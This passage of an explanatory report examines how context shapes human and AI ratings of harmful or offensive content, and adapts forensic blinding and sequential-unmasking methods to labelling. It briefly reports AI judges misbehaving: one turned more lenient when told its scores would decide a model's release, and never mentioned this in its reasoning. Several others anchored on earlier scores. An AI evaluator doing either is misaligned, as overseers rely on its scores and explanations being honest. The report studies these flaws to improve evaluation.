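| Likely race | 0.44 | 30.1% | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of offensiveness to anyone, but only information about race significantly lowered ratings of offensiveness to the workers themselves.

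There are at least two explanations for the drop. Workers who didn't know the dialect may have mistaken a friendly greeting for an insult, in which case the information helped them understand the tweet. But the workers who were given this information also received extra instructions, which made it obvious that the researchers were interested in race. About 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced their answers. That wish may have introduced a new bias that partly offset the existing one.

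The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a follow-up could do so by putting false dialect labels on some tweets, as other researchers have done with author labels on relationship advice. Workers who use the label to interpret words should change their ratings only for tweets containing words that mean something different in AAE. Workers who are trying to seem unprejudiced should be more lenient towards any tweet with an AAE label.

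The information could also make other raters more biased. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that drawing attention to an author's dialect or race sometimes strengthens raters' implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

### One slur, two possible authors

Dataset builders often don't know who wrote a post, so they can't tell raters. If the post contains a slur, they can still ask raters for two labels, one assuming the author belongs to the group the slur targets (in-group) and one assuming the author doesn't (out-group).

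Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, used posts based on 109 tweets by non-binary people, inserting different slurs into each. Six gender-queer annotators shared the labelling. They labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author was in-group and 82.4% if the author was out-group. However, most of the criteria in the definition of harm they used, including using a slur pejoratively, applied only to out-group authors. The researchers also removed 88 posts on which two annotators had given opposite labels. The gap is therefore better evidence of how far a guideline can make a label depend on the speaker than of what the annotators would have decided on their own.

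In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked raters for their own views on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target LGBTQIA+ people, Black people and women. The 21 raters belonged to the targeted communities, with six to nine raters for each slur. For each post, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if its author were in-group, and if the author were out-group. Raters tended to want fewer posts reported when they imagined an in-group author, except for the slur against women, which many people now use casually.

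The raters belonged to the same community, but their agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 for in-group authors and 0.15 for out-group authors, not far above chance, and −0.06 for the anti-Black slur with an out-group author. The low values may be partly arithmetic, because if almost everyone wants almost every such post reported, alpha can be near zero even though most labels match. But raters also read the same words differently in ways that knowing the author's identity wouldn't have settled. One took a post about "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

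The samples were small, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that their results generalize. They recruited through organizations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, whose members may think about moderation differently from other social media users. Asking both questions about each post also makes the contrast obvious, which may have encouraged raters to give different answers. But when ToxiGen's annotators answered a similar pair of questions about human and AI authors, their two sets of harm scores barely differed.

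The two-way question also shows that a blind label can depend on an assumption about the author. Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity scorer, processes only the text. For posts with the anti-Black slur, the average difference between its score and the share of raters who wanted a post reported was 0.14 when raters supposed an out-group author and 0.42 when they supposed an in-group one. In effect, it scored the posts as if outsiders had written them. A rater who needs to know who is speaking may also assume someone, so hiding the author doesn't remove the author from the judgment.

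Telling an AI judge which group the author belongs to may not be enough. Dorn and colleagues tested Llama 2, now a very old model. Only 19% of the posts it flagged as harmful were harmful according to the annotators' in-group labels. The figure was 18% when they told the model that the author was in-group, and it rose to 40% only when they also gave it four worked examples explaining how the author's identity affected the label.

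### Advice for a particular user

The listener can matter as much as the speaker, especially when a chatbot gives advice. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health and money questions that were based on Reddit posts and contained no personal details. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a low income, heavy debts, a chronic illness and little support from other people.

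An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for the user in a profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For users of medium vulnerability, scores fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on money questions. For users of low vulnerability, they stayed at about 5 or rose towards 6. As with the slurs, the blind judge was scoring the answers for an assumed person, here someone of roughly average vulnerability, so the profiles made it stricter only for some users.

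The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts. The pattern held for all three chatbots and both subjects, which Kempermann and colleagues consider preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. But the same judge produced every score, so any bias it has could affect all of them. For example, it might score financial advice as though anyone with a low income will misunderstand it. Deepseek Reasoner made a similar mistake when it scored political statements by what a Chinese person is supposed to believe.

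The lower score also doesn't show that the chatbots did anything wrong, because they had never seen the profiles. "How risky is this answer for this user?" and "How well did the chatbot respond to the information it had?" are different questions. A rater needs the profile to answer the first. For the second, the profile could lead them to blame the chatbot for ignoring facts it was never given. If the girl never mentioned her age, a rater who knows it can fairly call the reply dangerous for her, but should not call it careless for that reason alone.

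To test what happened when users revealed more, the researchers then added up to five personal facts to each question, collected new answers and had the judge score them again. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the blind scores. A rater who knows only what the user wrote may therefore still overlook some of the risk.

### Showing the preceding comment

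Raters may also misjudge a reply if they can't see the comment it answers. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, give the example of "Keep the hell out", which sounds hostile on its own but was a reply to someone asking for the title of "that 'hell out' movie".

Experiments disagree about whether context makes comments look more or less toxic:

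| Experiment | Material | Effect of showing earlier comments |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia discussion comments | 9 labels became toxic, 4 became non-toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 comments on news sites | Toxicity scores fell for 24% and rose for 10% |
| *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* | About 8,000 tweets | The number labelled toxic fell by half |

The first experiment, which Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) report in *Toxicity Detection*, was small, and 13 changed labels are too few to show much about the usual direction of change. Few of the comments in the second experiment were toxic in the first place, so context could still matter even though the yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7% of all comments. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared the two sets of labels for nearly all of the same comments. The original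 raters, who saw each comment alone, called 7.2% of them toxic, whereas the raters who saw the preceding comment called only 1.2% toxic. The two sets of raters came from different pools, so context may not account for the whole drop. The tweet experiment, *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), is better on this point because the same group of annotators labelled the tweets both with and without context, three months apart.

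Raters don't necessarily read the context they are given. In early tests, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that workers who received several earlier comments tended to ignore them all. The researchers cut the context to the thread's title and the preceding comment. They also asked workers whether that comment was more or less toxic than the reply, a question workers couldn't answer without reading the comment.

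AI judges may read the context and still misjudge the reply. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of hostility. Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, it flagged as toxic 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels wrongly showed conversations becoming more toxic as they go on. Seeing the preceding comment should have made it clear that "you" was part of a normal exchange, but Haiku overstated the increase by 1.59 percentage points per level of reply with that comment and 1.29 without it.

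### Correction or new bias?

All these experiments show that extra information changes labels, but a changed label isn't necessarily a better one. Most value-laden labels have no answer key to check against.

A team can begin by asking how people will use the system trained on its labels, as *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) recommends for any annotation task. In the dialect experiment, the answer affects how to interpret the drop from 0.55 to 0.44. If "offensive to anyone" includes strangers who know nothing about the author, then the author's race shouldn't make much difference, and the drop looks like a bias. If it means anyone who understands the dialect, the drop could be a correction. But stating the target only establishes whether a fact may change the label, not by how much. The correct figure might be 0.50 or 0.30 instead of 0.44.

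Another approach is to trust the people the language affects. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had members of eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people, label posts about their own group, and treated their labels as the standard. Outsiders disagreed with them on 27.5% of posts, more often because they saw harm where members saw none. Members are more likely to recognize a hostile stereotype or a friendly use of a slur, so their labels are good evidence about how a community uses language. But the slur raters disagreed with each other too much to provide a single standard, and it was unclear even who counted as a member. One trans participant felt like an outsider to the anti-gay slur because they regarded it as a word for gay men to reclaim.

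Higher agreement among annotators doesn't reliably show that their labels have been corrected either, because a shared stereotype can produce agreement as easily as a relevant fact can. Hate speech may also have no single correct label, as *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) points out.

In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) examined the 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed in the tweet experiment. In 55% of them, annotators needed the context to judge the tweet. In 21%, the first label had been wrong regardless of context, and in 14% the tweet was so unclear that either label was arbitrary. In the remaining 10%, the context may have misled the annotators. For example, they stopped calling a tweet toxic that described a man as "a disgusting excuse for a human" after reading an earlier tweet that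 accused him of sexual assault. The accusation might explain the insult, but the tweet is still insulting.

By this count, context corrected errors in the labels far more often than it introduced them. However, one member of the research team made all the decisions, and another person might have divided the cases differently. A stronger version of the study would use several people who don't know which label came from which condition.

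Evidence that the blind labels are biased would also help. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist. If being told a post's dialect mainly moved those people's ratings closer to everyone else's, that would suggest the information corrects a bias. The correlation was only 0.09, though, so these beliefs probably explain only a small part of the difference between raters.

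The most useful test may be whether a fact changes the labels only where it should. If author identity matters because of reclamation, it should affect the labels on posts that use a slur with pride and make little difference to those on plain abuse. Chance and colleagues found roughly this pattern, although their sample was too small for statistical significance. Raters who were simply lenient towards in-group authors would have excused the abuse too. Yue and Vance apply a similar idea, which they compare to a placebo, by looking for patterns in an AI judge's flags on comments that people consider harmless.

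A labelling team can plan such a test before it shows raters a new fact. Knowing that the girl is 16 should raise the harm score raters give to a reply that tells her to break with her guardian, but not to one that helps her with fractions. If it raises both scores, the raters are reacting to her age in general rather than to the risk it creates.

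## How do forensic laboratories decide what an examiner may see?

A fingerprint examiner compares a print from a crime scene with a suspect's print and decides whether the same finger made both. The police file may record that the crime-scene print came from a curved bottle, which helps explain why it looks distorted. It may also record that the suspect has confessed, which has no bearing on what the ridges look like but could bias the examiner. Hiding the whole file would keep the examiner from learning about the bottle, so forensic scientists have developed ways to sort the information and control the order in which examiners see it.

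### What case information does to examiners

In 2006, Itiel Dror and David Charlton gave six experienced fingerprint examiners eight sets of prints each that the examiners had judged before. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, according to Stewart and Kukucka (2025) in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. That is only a handful of decisions, and some might have changed without this information. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility of...*, cites a study in which examiners who judged the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time.

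The best-known DNA experiment used a real gang-rape case. One attacker had agreed to testify against other men in return for a lighter sentence, but state law required further evidence to support his testimony. Analysts at the original laboratory examined a mixture of several people's DNA and concluded that one of the accused could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, gave the same data to 17 analysts at another laboratory without telling them about the plea bargain. Only one agreed with the original conclusion, while twelve excluded the man and four called the result inconclusive.

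The 17 analysts followed the same guidelines and still disagreed, so the mixture clearly left room for judgment. The experiment is weaker evidence that knowing about the plea bargain influenced the original team, because nobody had randomly assigned analysts to know about it, and the team might have reached the same conclusion without it, as one of the 17 did.

By 2019, researchers at the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, had found 29 studies of such biases in 14 forensic disciplines, according to their summary for CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. Among the studies of practitioners and trainees, information about the suspect or the crime influenced conclusions in 9 of 11, and knowing a previous examiner's decision did so in all four that tested it. This suggests that showing raters earlier labels could bias them too. However, Curley, Munro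 and colleagues point out in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that many of the experiments were small or lacked a control group. They also describe studies of bullets and shoe prints in which context made no difference.

Two experiments from 2025 had larger samples but tested ordinary people instead of examiners. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people to check the results of face-recognition software. Each participant compared a surveillance image of a robber with three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates different backgrounds, so that one had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery and one had served in the military. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man with similar past crimes, 26% the man in prison and 23% the former serviceman. The man in prison could not have committed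 the robbery, but some participants may have noticed that he had been in prison without noticing when.

In a second task, the same participants saw a made-up confidence score from the software beside each face. They rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the robber, but didn't choose it more often. The two tasks used faces of different races, so the difference in results may not come from the type of information.

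Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short CCTV clips, each followed by a photograph, and asked whether both showed the same man. Before most of the photographs, participants read the supposed opinion of a "super-recognizer", a person with an exceptional memory for faces. Half of these opinions were wrong. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of six:

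| Clip and photograph | Correct opinion | No opinion | Wrong opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same man | 5.01 | 4.94 | 4.53 |
| Different men | 5.00 | 4.72 | 4.53 |

A correct opinion significantly improved accuracy only when the men were different people, and a wrong opinion significantly reduced it only when they were the same person. Participants who were good at recognizing faces were not clearly less swayed by the opinions, although only one scored high enough to count as a super-recognizer.

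### Sorting the file

A laboratory can control what examiners learn, or it can show them everything and tell them to ignore what doesn't matter. Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that the second approach fails because people can't remove a bias by willpower, and that trying to may even strengthen it. In 2015 the National Commission on Forensic Science, in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, took the view that examiners should rely only on facts they need to draw a conclusion from the physical evidence by an accepted method.

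Thompson turns this into a test. Let E be what the examiner observes in the two prints, H the hypothesis that they have the same source, and A the hypothesis that they have different sources. P(E | H) is the probability of observing E if H is true. A fact C from the file is task-relevant if it changes the probability of the observations under either hypothesis:

P(E | H, C) ≠ P(E | H), or P(E | A, C) ≠ P(E | A)

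An examiner may know that a print came from a curved bottle, because a curved surface can make two prints from the same finger look different. The examiner may also know that police collected a suspect's shoe six months after the crime, since the sole will have worn down in the meantime. But the examiner may not know that the suspect confessed, because a confession doesn't affect how alike the two prints should look, whether or not he left the print. It changes only how likely it is that he left it, which is a question for the court. For the same reason, the examiner may not know the suspect's criminal record or that another examiner found he left a different print at the scene.

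Examiners still see much irrelevant information. The 183 forensic analysts whom CSAFE researchers surveyed about 16 types of case information generally did not consider facts about the suspect or victim necessary for their work. Yet Dror reports that fingerprint examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time.

One solution is to divide the work between a case manager and an examiner. The manager reads the whole file, talks to the police and decides which items to test and how. The examiner receives the items and the task-relevant facts. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 proposal for DNA laboratories, gives an example in which the surface a stain is on determines how to extract the DNA. The manager needs to know about the surface, and can supervise the testing without telling the analyst about the suspect. Dror and Hampikian followed a similar principle when they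 gave their 17 analysts the DNA concentration and the laboratory settings but not the story of the crime.

Curley, Munro and colleagues cite forensic scientists who object to blinding because they fear that an examiner who knows nothing about a case will run useless tests or answer the wrong question. Having a case manager also addresses this concern, because someone who knows the case still chooses the tests. But the manager isn't blind and could choose items that favour the police's theory, much as an unblinded doctor's summary can mislead a blinded committee in a clinical trial.

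### Linear sequential unmasking

The suspect's own print is harder to deal with. An examiner can't make a comparison without it, but an examiner who studies it first may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed linear sequential unmasking, which delays such information instead of withholding it. For a fingerprint, it works like this:

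1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features.
2. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within set limits, and documents every change.

Limits on revising the first analysis matter because an examiner who could freely rewrite it might make it fit the suspect. The limits can't be absolute, though, since a second look sometimes reveals a mistake. DNA laboratories already know that analysts can interpret the crime-scene sample first, because they have to do so when police have no suspect, before anyone can search a database for a match.

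The original method is for comparisons, but many forensic decisions don't involve a reference sample. A pathologist deciding how someone died, for example, may have a body, a medical history and a police account. The expanded version, LSU-E, covers these decisions too. Experts again leave out irrelevant facts, start with the evidence itself and record a judgment before learning more. They then take the remaining facts in an order based on three criteria, which Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) set out in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*:

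- **Biasing power:** facts that are less likely to sway the expert come earlier.
- **Objectivity:** a video of an event comes before a witness's account of it.
- **Relevance:** facts that matter more to the decision come earlier.

The pathologist would therefore examine the body and write down a conclusion before reading the medical history. If the history changed that conclusion, the record would show what changed and when. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a tool to help laboratories apply the method to casework.

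LSU-E's criteria can conflict, and it has no rule for how much each should count. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse, given a video of the police interview, its transcript and a statement from the suspect. Nineteen would read the transcript, then watch the video, then read the suspect's statement. Another 16 would watch the video before reading the transcript, and would also leave the statement until last. The video is the more objective record, but some of the psychologists worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

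Showing examiners a powerful fact later may not reduce its influence either. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* examined how people classified deaths from a single gunshot wound, where an autopsy often can't settle the manner of death. Participants relied more on the circumstances than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first, and changed their initial conclusions to fit the circumstances. That may have been reasonable if the circumstances were more informative. The log of changes is still useful because a reader can see how much of the final conclusion came from the autopsy.

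For face recognition, Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the software's scores until the user has recorded a decision. They also recommend that a second person check the decision without knowing what the first concluded, so that the first person's expectations can't influence the check.

### Does context make examiners more accurate?

Curley, Munro and colleagues argue that even irrelevant context can help examiners reach the right answer. Police don't choose suspects at random, so most comparisons in real casework are probably true matches, and a hint in favour of a match will usually be correct. An examiner who uses the hint combines new evidence with what was already likely, as one should in Bayesian reasoning. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015), a post on a forensic-science law blog, compares this with how statisticians often accept a slightly biased estimate because it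 tends to be closer to the true value.

In the super-recognizer experiment, participants scored about 5.0 out of 6 with a correct opinion, 4.8 with none and 4.5 with a wrong one, averaged over both kinds of trial. If people's reactions didn't depend on how often the opinions were right, the opinions would improve accuracy once a little over 60% of them were correct, and a confession could well be more reliable than that.

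Thompson accepts that context may make examiners right more often, but argues that it can still make their evidence less useful to a court. Examiners report an identification when two prints look similar enough to pass a threshold in their own minds. Learning that the suspect confessed may lower that threshold, perhaps without the examiner noticing.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that suspects confessed in 1,000 cases, and that the suspect left the print in 800 of them and somebody else did in the other 200. A blinded examiner identifies the suspect as the source of the print in 60% of the 800 cases and 1% of the 200. An examiner who knows about the confession has a lower threshold and identifies the suspect in 80% and 4%.

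| | Blinded examiner | Informed examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications, out of 800 | 480 | 640 |
| False identifications, out of 200 | 2 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 678 | 832 |
| Likelihood ratio | 60% / 1% = 60 | 80% / 4% = 20 |

The informed examiner makes many more correct decisions, which include rightly not identifying a suspect, but also makes four times as many false identifications. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often an examiner identifies a suspect who left the print than one who didn't, falls by two-thirds. An identification therefore adds less to the other evidence.

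The jury also hears about the confession. Among suspects who confessed, the odds that the suspect left the print are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. Jurors who assume the examiner worked blind will multiply 4 by 60 and get 240 to 1. The correct odds are 4 × 20, or 80 to 1, which matches the 640 correct and 8 false identifications in the table. The jurors have counted part of the confession twice, once directly and again through its effect on the fingerprint result.

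In the extreme case, an examiner could declare a match after every confession without looking at the prints and be right in 800 cases out of 1,000, compared with 678 for the blinded examiner. But these identifications would add no evidence beyond the confessions, so the odds would still be 4 to 1, while the jury would believe they were 240 to 1. Some forensic scientists call this the criminalist's paradox, because what makes the examiner more accurate also makes the court more likely to go wrong.

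Something similar happened in Josiah Sutton's wrongful conviction for rape. According to Curley, Munro and colleagues, the victim's identification of Sutton influenced the interpretation of a DNA mixture, and the DNA result may then have influenced the victim's testimony. The jury treated the identification and the DNA result as independent evidence.

Thompson estimated the size of the threshold effect with a model based on a large test of fingerprint examiners. The model measures similarity in standard deviations above the average for prints from different people. Lowering the threshold from 2.97 to 2.75 cut the likelihood ratio from about 500 to 250. Thompson then added a simplified court that convicts when an eyewitness and the examiner both identify the suspect, and convicts half the time when the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the fingerprint result is inconclusive. Lowering the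 identification threshold from 3 to 2, with a matching drop in the threshold for excluding a suspect, raised the share of guilty people convicted from 62% to 74% and the share of innocent people convicted from 1.6% to 6.3%.

This analysis only partly refutes the claim that context helps, though Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023) treat it as a refutation in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*. Thompson also scored the overall results, counting a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. The highest threshold scored best when 10% of suspects were guilty, and the lowest scored best when 90% were. By this measure, a lower threshold might therefore do more good than harm if most suspects are guilty, as the defenders of context suppose.

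Thompson's case against letting examiners adjust their thresholds then depends on other arguments. Examiners usually hear only the police's side, so they can't reliably tell which suspects are likely to be guilty. Weighing the whole case is also the court's job. And many people would reject a policy that puts more innocent people at risk to convict more of the guilty. At the least, an examiner who lowers the threshold should say so, so that the court can allow for it.

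Many European examiners avoid the threshold for declaring a match by reporting how strongly the evidence supports one. But an examiner who knows about a confession may still overstate that strength, so Thompson recommends blinding examiners whichever format a laboratory uses. For the same reason, a seven-point harm scale might not protect raters from bias.

### Forensic work has a true answer

Whether a print came from the suspect's finger is a matter of fact, so a laboratory can test its examiners on pairs of prints whose source it knows and count their errors. Albright and colleagues report that the Houston Forensic Science Center mixes such tests into ordinary casework so that examiners don't know when they are being tested. A laboratory could add a confession to some of the test files to measure directly whether context makes its examiners more accurate.

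Harm labels have no such answer key, so a labelling team can measure how much knowing a case's source changes its labels, but can't count the errors this causes. Assessing a child's testimony falls between the two, because the abuse did or didn't happen but the psychologist may never find out which. That makes it hard to test which order of evidence works best.

Thompson's test of relevance also needs adapting, because a harm label isn't a conclusion about a hidden source. The age of the girl who asked about her father is part of what makes the advice risky, rather than evidence of a harm that exists independently of her.

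Double counting can happen even when there is no true answer. If a rater copies an AI judge's score and the dataset records the two scores as independent, one opinion is counted twice. A labelling team could also use the forensic sequence for AI outputs, because recording a judgment before revealing more information doesn't require an answer key either.

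## Which facts should raters of AI outputs see, and in what order?

A labelling team can adapt the forensic test of relevance to each field of its case records. The version below combines that test with Röttger and colleagues' advice to decide first what a label is for. It isn't an established standard, and no experiment has shown that it improves labels.

1. Write down the label target, including whose harm or whose act is in question.
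2. Ask whether two cases that are alike except for this field should ever get different labels.
3. Show raters the field only if the answer is yes.

Raters need to see the target first because they will otherwise supply their own. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes "constructed preferences", ratings that people make up on the spot from whatever criteria happen to be salient. A model's name at the top of the screen could easily become one of those criteria.

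If a fact ever affects how a reply should be rated, the team should show it to raters throughout the dataset rather than choosing fields case by case. A user's age makes no difference to a reply about fractions, but it does to some replies about leaving home. If ages appeared only beside dangerous replies, raters would soon learn to treat an age as a warning.

The table applies the test to three targets. Offensiveness of wording means how offensive the words are, whoever sends them. Harm to this user means the damage the reply is likely to do to the person who received it. Blame for the act means how far the author fell short, given what the author knew.

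| Field | Offensiveness of wording | Harm to this user | Blame for the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Hide | Hide | Hide |
| Human or AI authorship | Hide | Show only what the user believed | Disputed |
| Speaker identity | Hide, unless the target is how the speaker's own group reads the words | Show if it changes what the words mean to the user | Show if it changes what the speaker was doing |
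| User profile | Hide | Show the facts that affect the risk | Show only what the author knew |
| System prompt | Hide | Hide | Show |
| Real or synthetic origin | Hide | Hide | Hide |
| Intended label | Hide | Hide | Hide |
| Earlier labels | Hide | Hide | Hide |

The system prompt is the set of instructions a company gives an assistant before a conversation starts. In the running example, it told Model B to sound warm. That instruction can change who is to blame for the tone, because the company asked for warmth, but not the harm to the girl, who reads the same reply whether or not the instruction exists.

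Her age affects blame only if Model B knew it. A team that wants both labels from the same rater should therefore ask about blame first, while the rater knows only what Model B knew, and then reveal her age and ask about harm. In the opposite order, the rater would have to ignore her age when judging blame.

The model's name fails the test in every column. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) confirms that reading an AI judge's explanations is no substitute for hiding the name from the judge.

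### Earlier labels and AI suggestions

Earlier labels also fail the test for every target, because a reply doesn't become more harmful when someone else gives it a 6. Teams show raters these labels because checking a suggested label should be quicker than starting from nothing.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations, on showing annotators an AI's suggestions. In the main part, crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and tagged each with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. A tag counted if at least three of five workers chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had chosen, while those who saw GPT-4's tags first chose 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented the tags. Telling workers that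 the tags came from an AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found the tags.

The suggestions then distorted the results that Schroeder and colleagues calculated from the labels. The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises when a model finds the right tags and falls when it adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 excerpts according to the unaided workers and in 19 according to those who saw suggestions, enough to change a health department's understanding of why people got vaccinated. Agreement among workers also rose, with all five choosing 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided and 38% when the tags were already highlighted.

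Workers spent longer on each excerpt with the suggestions (between 66 and 91 seconds) than without them (54 seconds), though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

Some of GPT-4's tags for conversation themes may have been better than the crowd's. There is little reason to expect value-laden labels to be safer than theme tags, since Krügel and colleagues found that a chatbot's advice strongly affected whether people thought it right to push a man off a bridge.

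Raters might still catch suggestions that are clearly wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of the errors that amounted to a misspelt number, but only 31% of those that they had to understand the rules for what counts as an emission to recognize. A wrong harm score is more like the second type of error, because a rater can't see that a 2 is wrong without applying the norm.

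Participants also rejected fewer of the AI's figures if the form made them supply a correction for each one they rejected. This did not lower their overall accuracy, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but a labelling team would have got more of the AI's answers back. An interface that lets raters accept a score with one click but requires a written reason for changing it probably has the same effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors, while a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

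Earlier scores sway AI judges too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and collected about 185,000 valid scores. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The earlier score may not explain the whole effect, because the prompts also said how many attempts there had been.

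The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 marketing messages that people had already sorted into three classes, from compliant to prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when given no earlier label, but only 11.3% when given the wrong one. The researchers also attached false labels to messages that the classifier had got right. Of the 167 that GPT-4.1 labelled correctly when given no label, it switched to the false label on 17.

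A warning to ignore the earlier label removed the average loss of accuracy on these messages. A similar warning did not reduce the shift in numerical scores in a test on one text, and asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step made that shift larger. These are older models, and a current judge may behave differently. But a team can avoid the problem by leaving earlier labels out of the prompt, which Kapetanovic and colleagues call the direct safeguard.

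### Real and synthetic cases

The advice to hide whether a case is real or synthetic rests on argument alone, since no published experiment seems to have varied only what raters were told about this. The closest findings come from other situations.

The review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes an experiment in which people could keep money or spare someone an electric shock. They kept more money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. Real consequences can therefore change moral decisions, but these people had their own money at stake, whereas a rater gains nothing from either label.

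AI judges' scores can also change when the prompt states what those scores will lead to. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three judges the same 1,520 replies and varied one sentence about the consequences for the model that wrote them. On one set of subtly harmful replies, a version of DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% unsafe without that sentence, but only 23.3% when the prompt said that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. It was therefore more lenient when a mistake would matter most. None of its 4,560 written chains of reasoning mentioned the consequences. A note saying that a case is real might also suggest that more is at stake, but the study did not test the effect of information about a case's origin.

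If a team marks only some cases in a pool as synthetic, raters may treat every unmarked case as real. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that when only some posts carry a warning, readers find the rest more credible. It also cites an experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles, in which an AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

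A team can avoid most of these difficulties by how it words the question. "How much harm would this reply do to a user in this situation?" makes sense for both real and invented users. If the company wants to count only harm to real people, an analyst can remove the synthetic cases after the labelling. A rater who reads about a child in danger may still want to raise an alarm. Raters can flag any case that would need action if it were real, and someone who can see the hidden field can check whether it is.

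### Blind-first labelling

Raters can see a relevant fact from the start if it is unlikely to sway them more than it should. If it might sway them too much, or if the team wants to know how much a label depends on it, raters can record a label first and see the fact afterwards. This blind-first labelling follows the same principle as linear sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories.

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) provides a close model. Participants read a real-life moral dilemma and recorded a verdict and their confidence in it. They then either saw information about how other people had judged it or did a control task, and recorded a final verdict and confidence.

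With the girl's conversation, and harm to this user as the target, it might go like this:

1. The rater sees her message and the reply, scores the harm as 2 and reports 60% confidence.
2. The software locks that score and reveals one sentence, "The user is 16 and lives with her father, her only guardian."
3. The rater changes the score to 6, reports 85% confidence and adds a reason, "She could lose her home."

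The dataset stores both scores, both confidence ratings, the reason, the time of each entry and the exact sentence that the rater saw. The 6 is the label because it accounts for her situation. The 2 probably reflects a user the rater imagined, perhaps an adult, so it isn't a score for the wording alone. The rater never sees the model's name, because revealing it would unblind them for every later reply that resembles Model B's.

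People also change their minds because someone asks them twice, so the team needs a control group that rereads the case and learns nothing new. Suppose the average score rises from 2.6 to 5.0 among raters who learn the girl's age and situation, and from 2.6 to 2.9 in the control group. The new information accounts for about 2.1 points of the 2.4-point rise.

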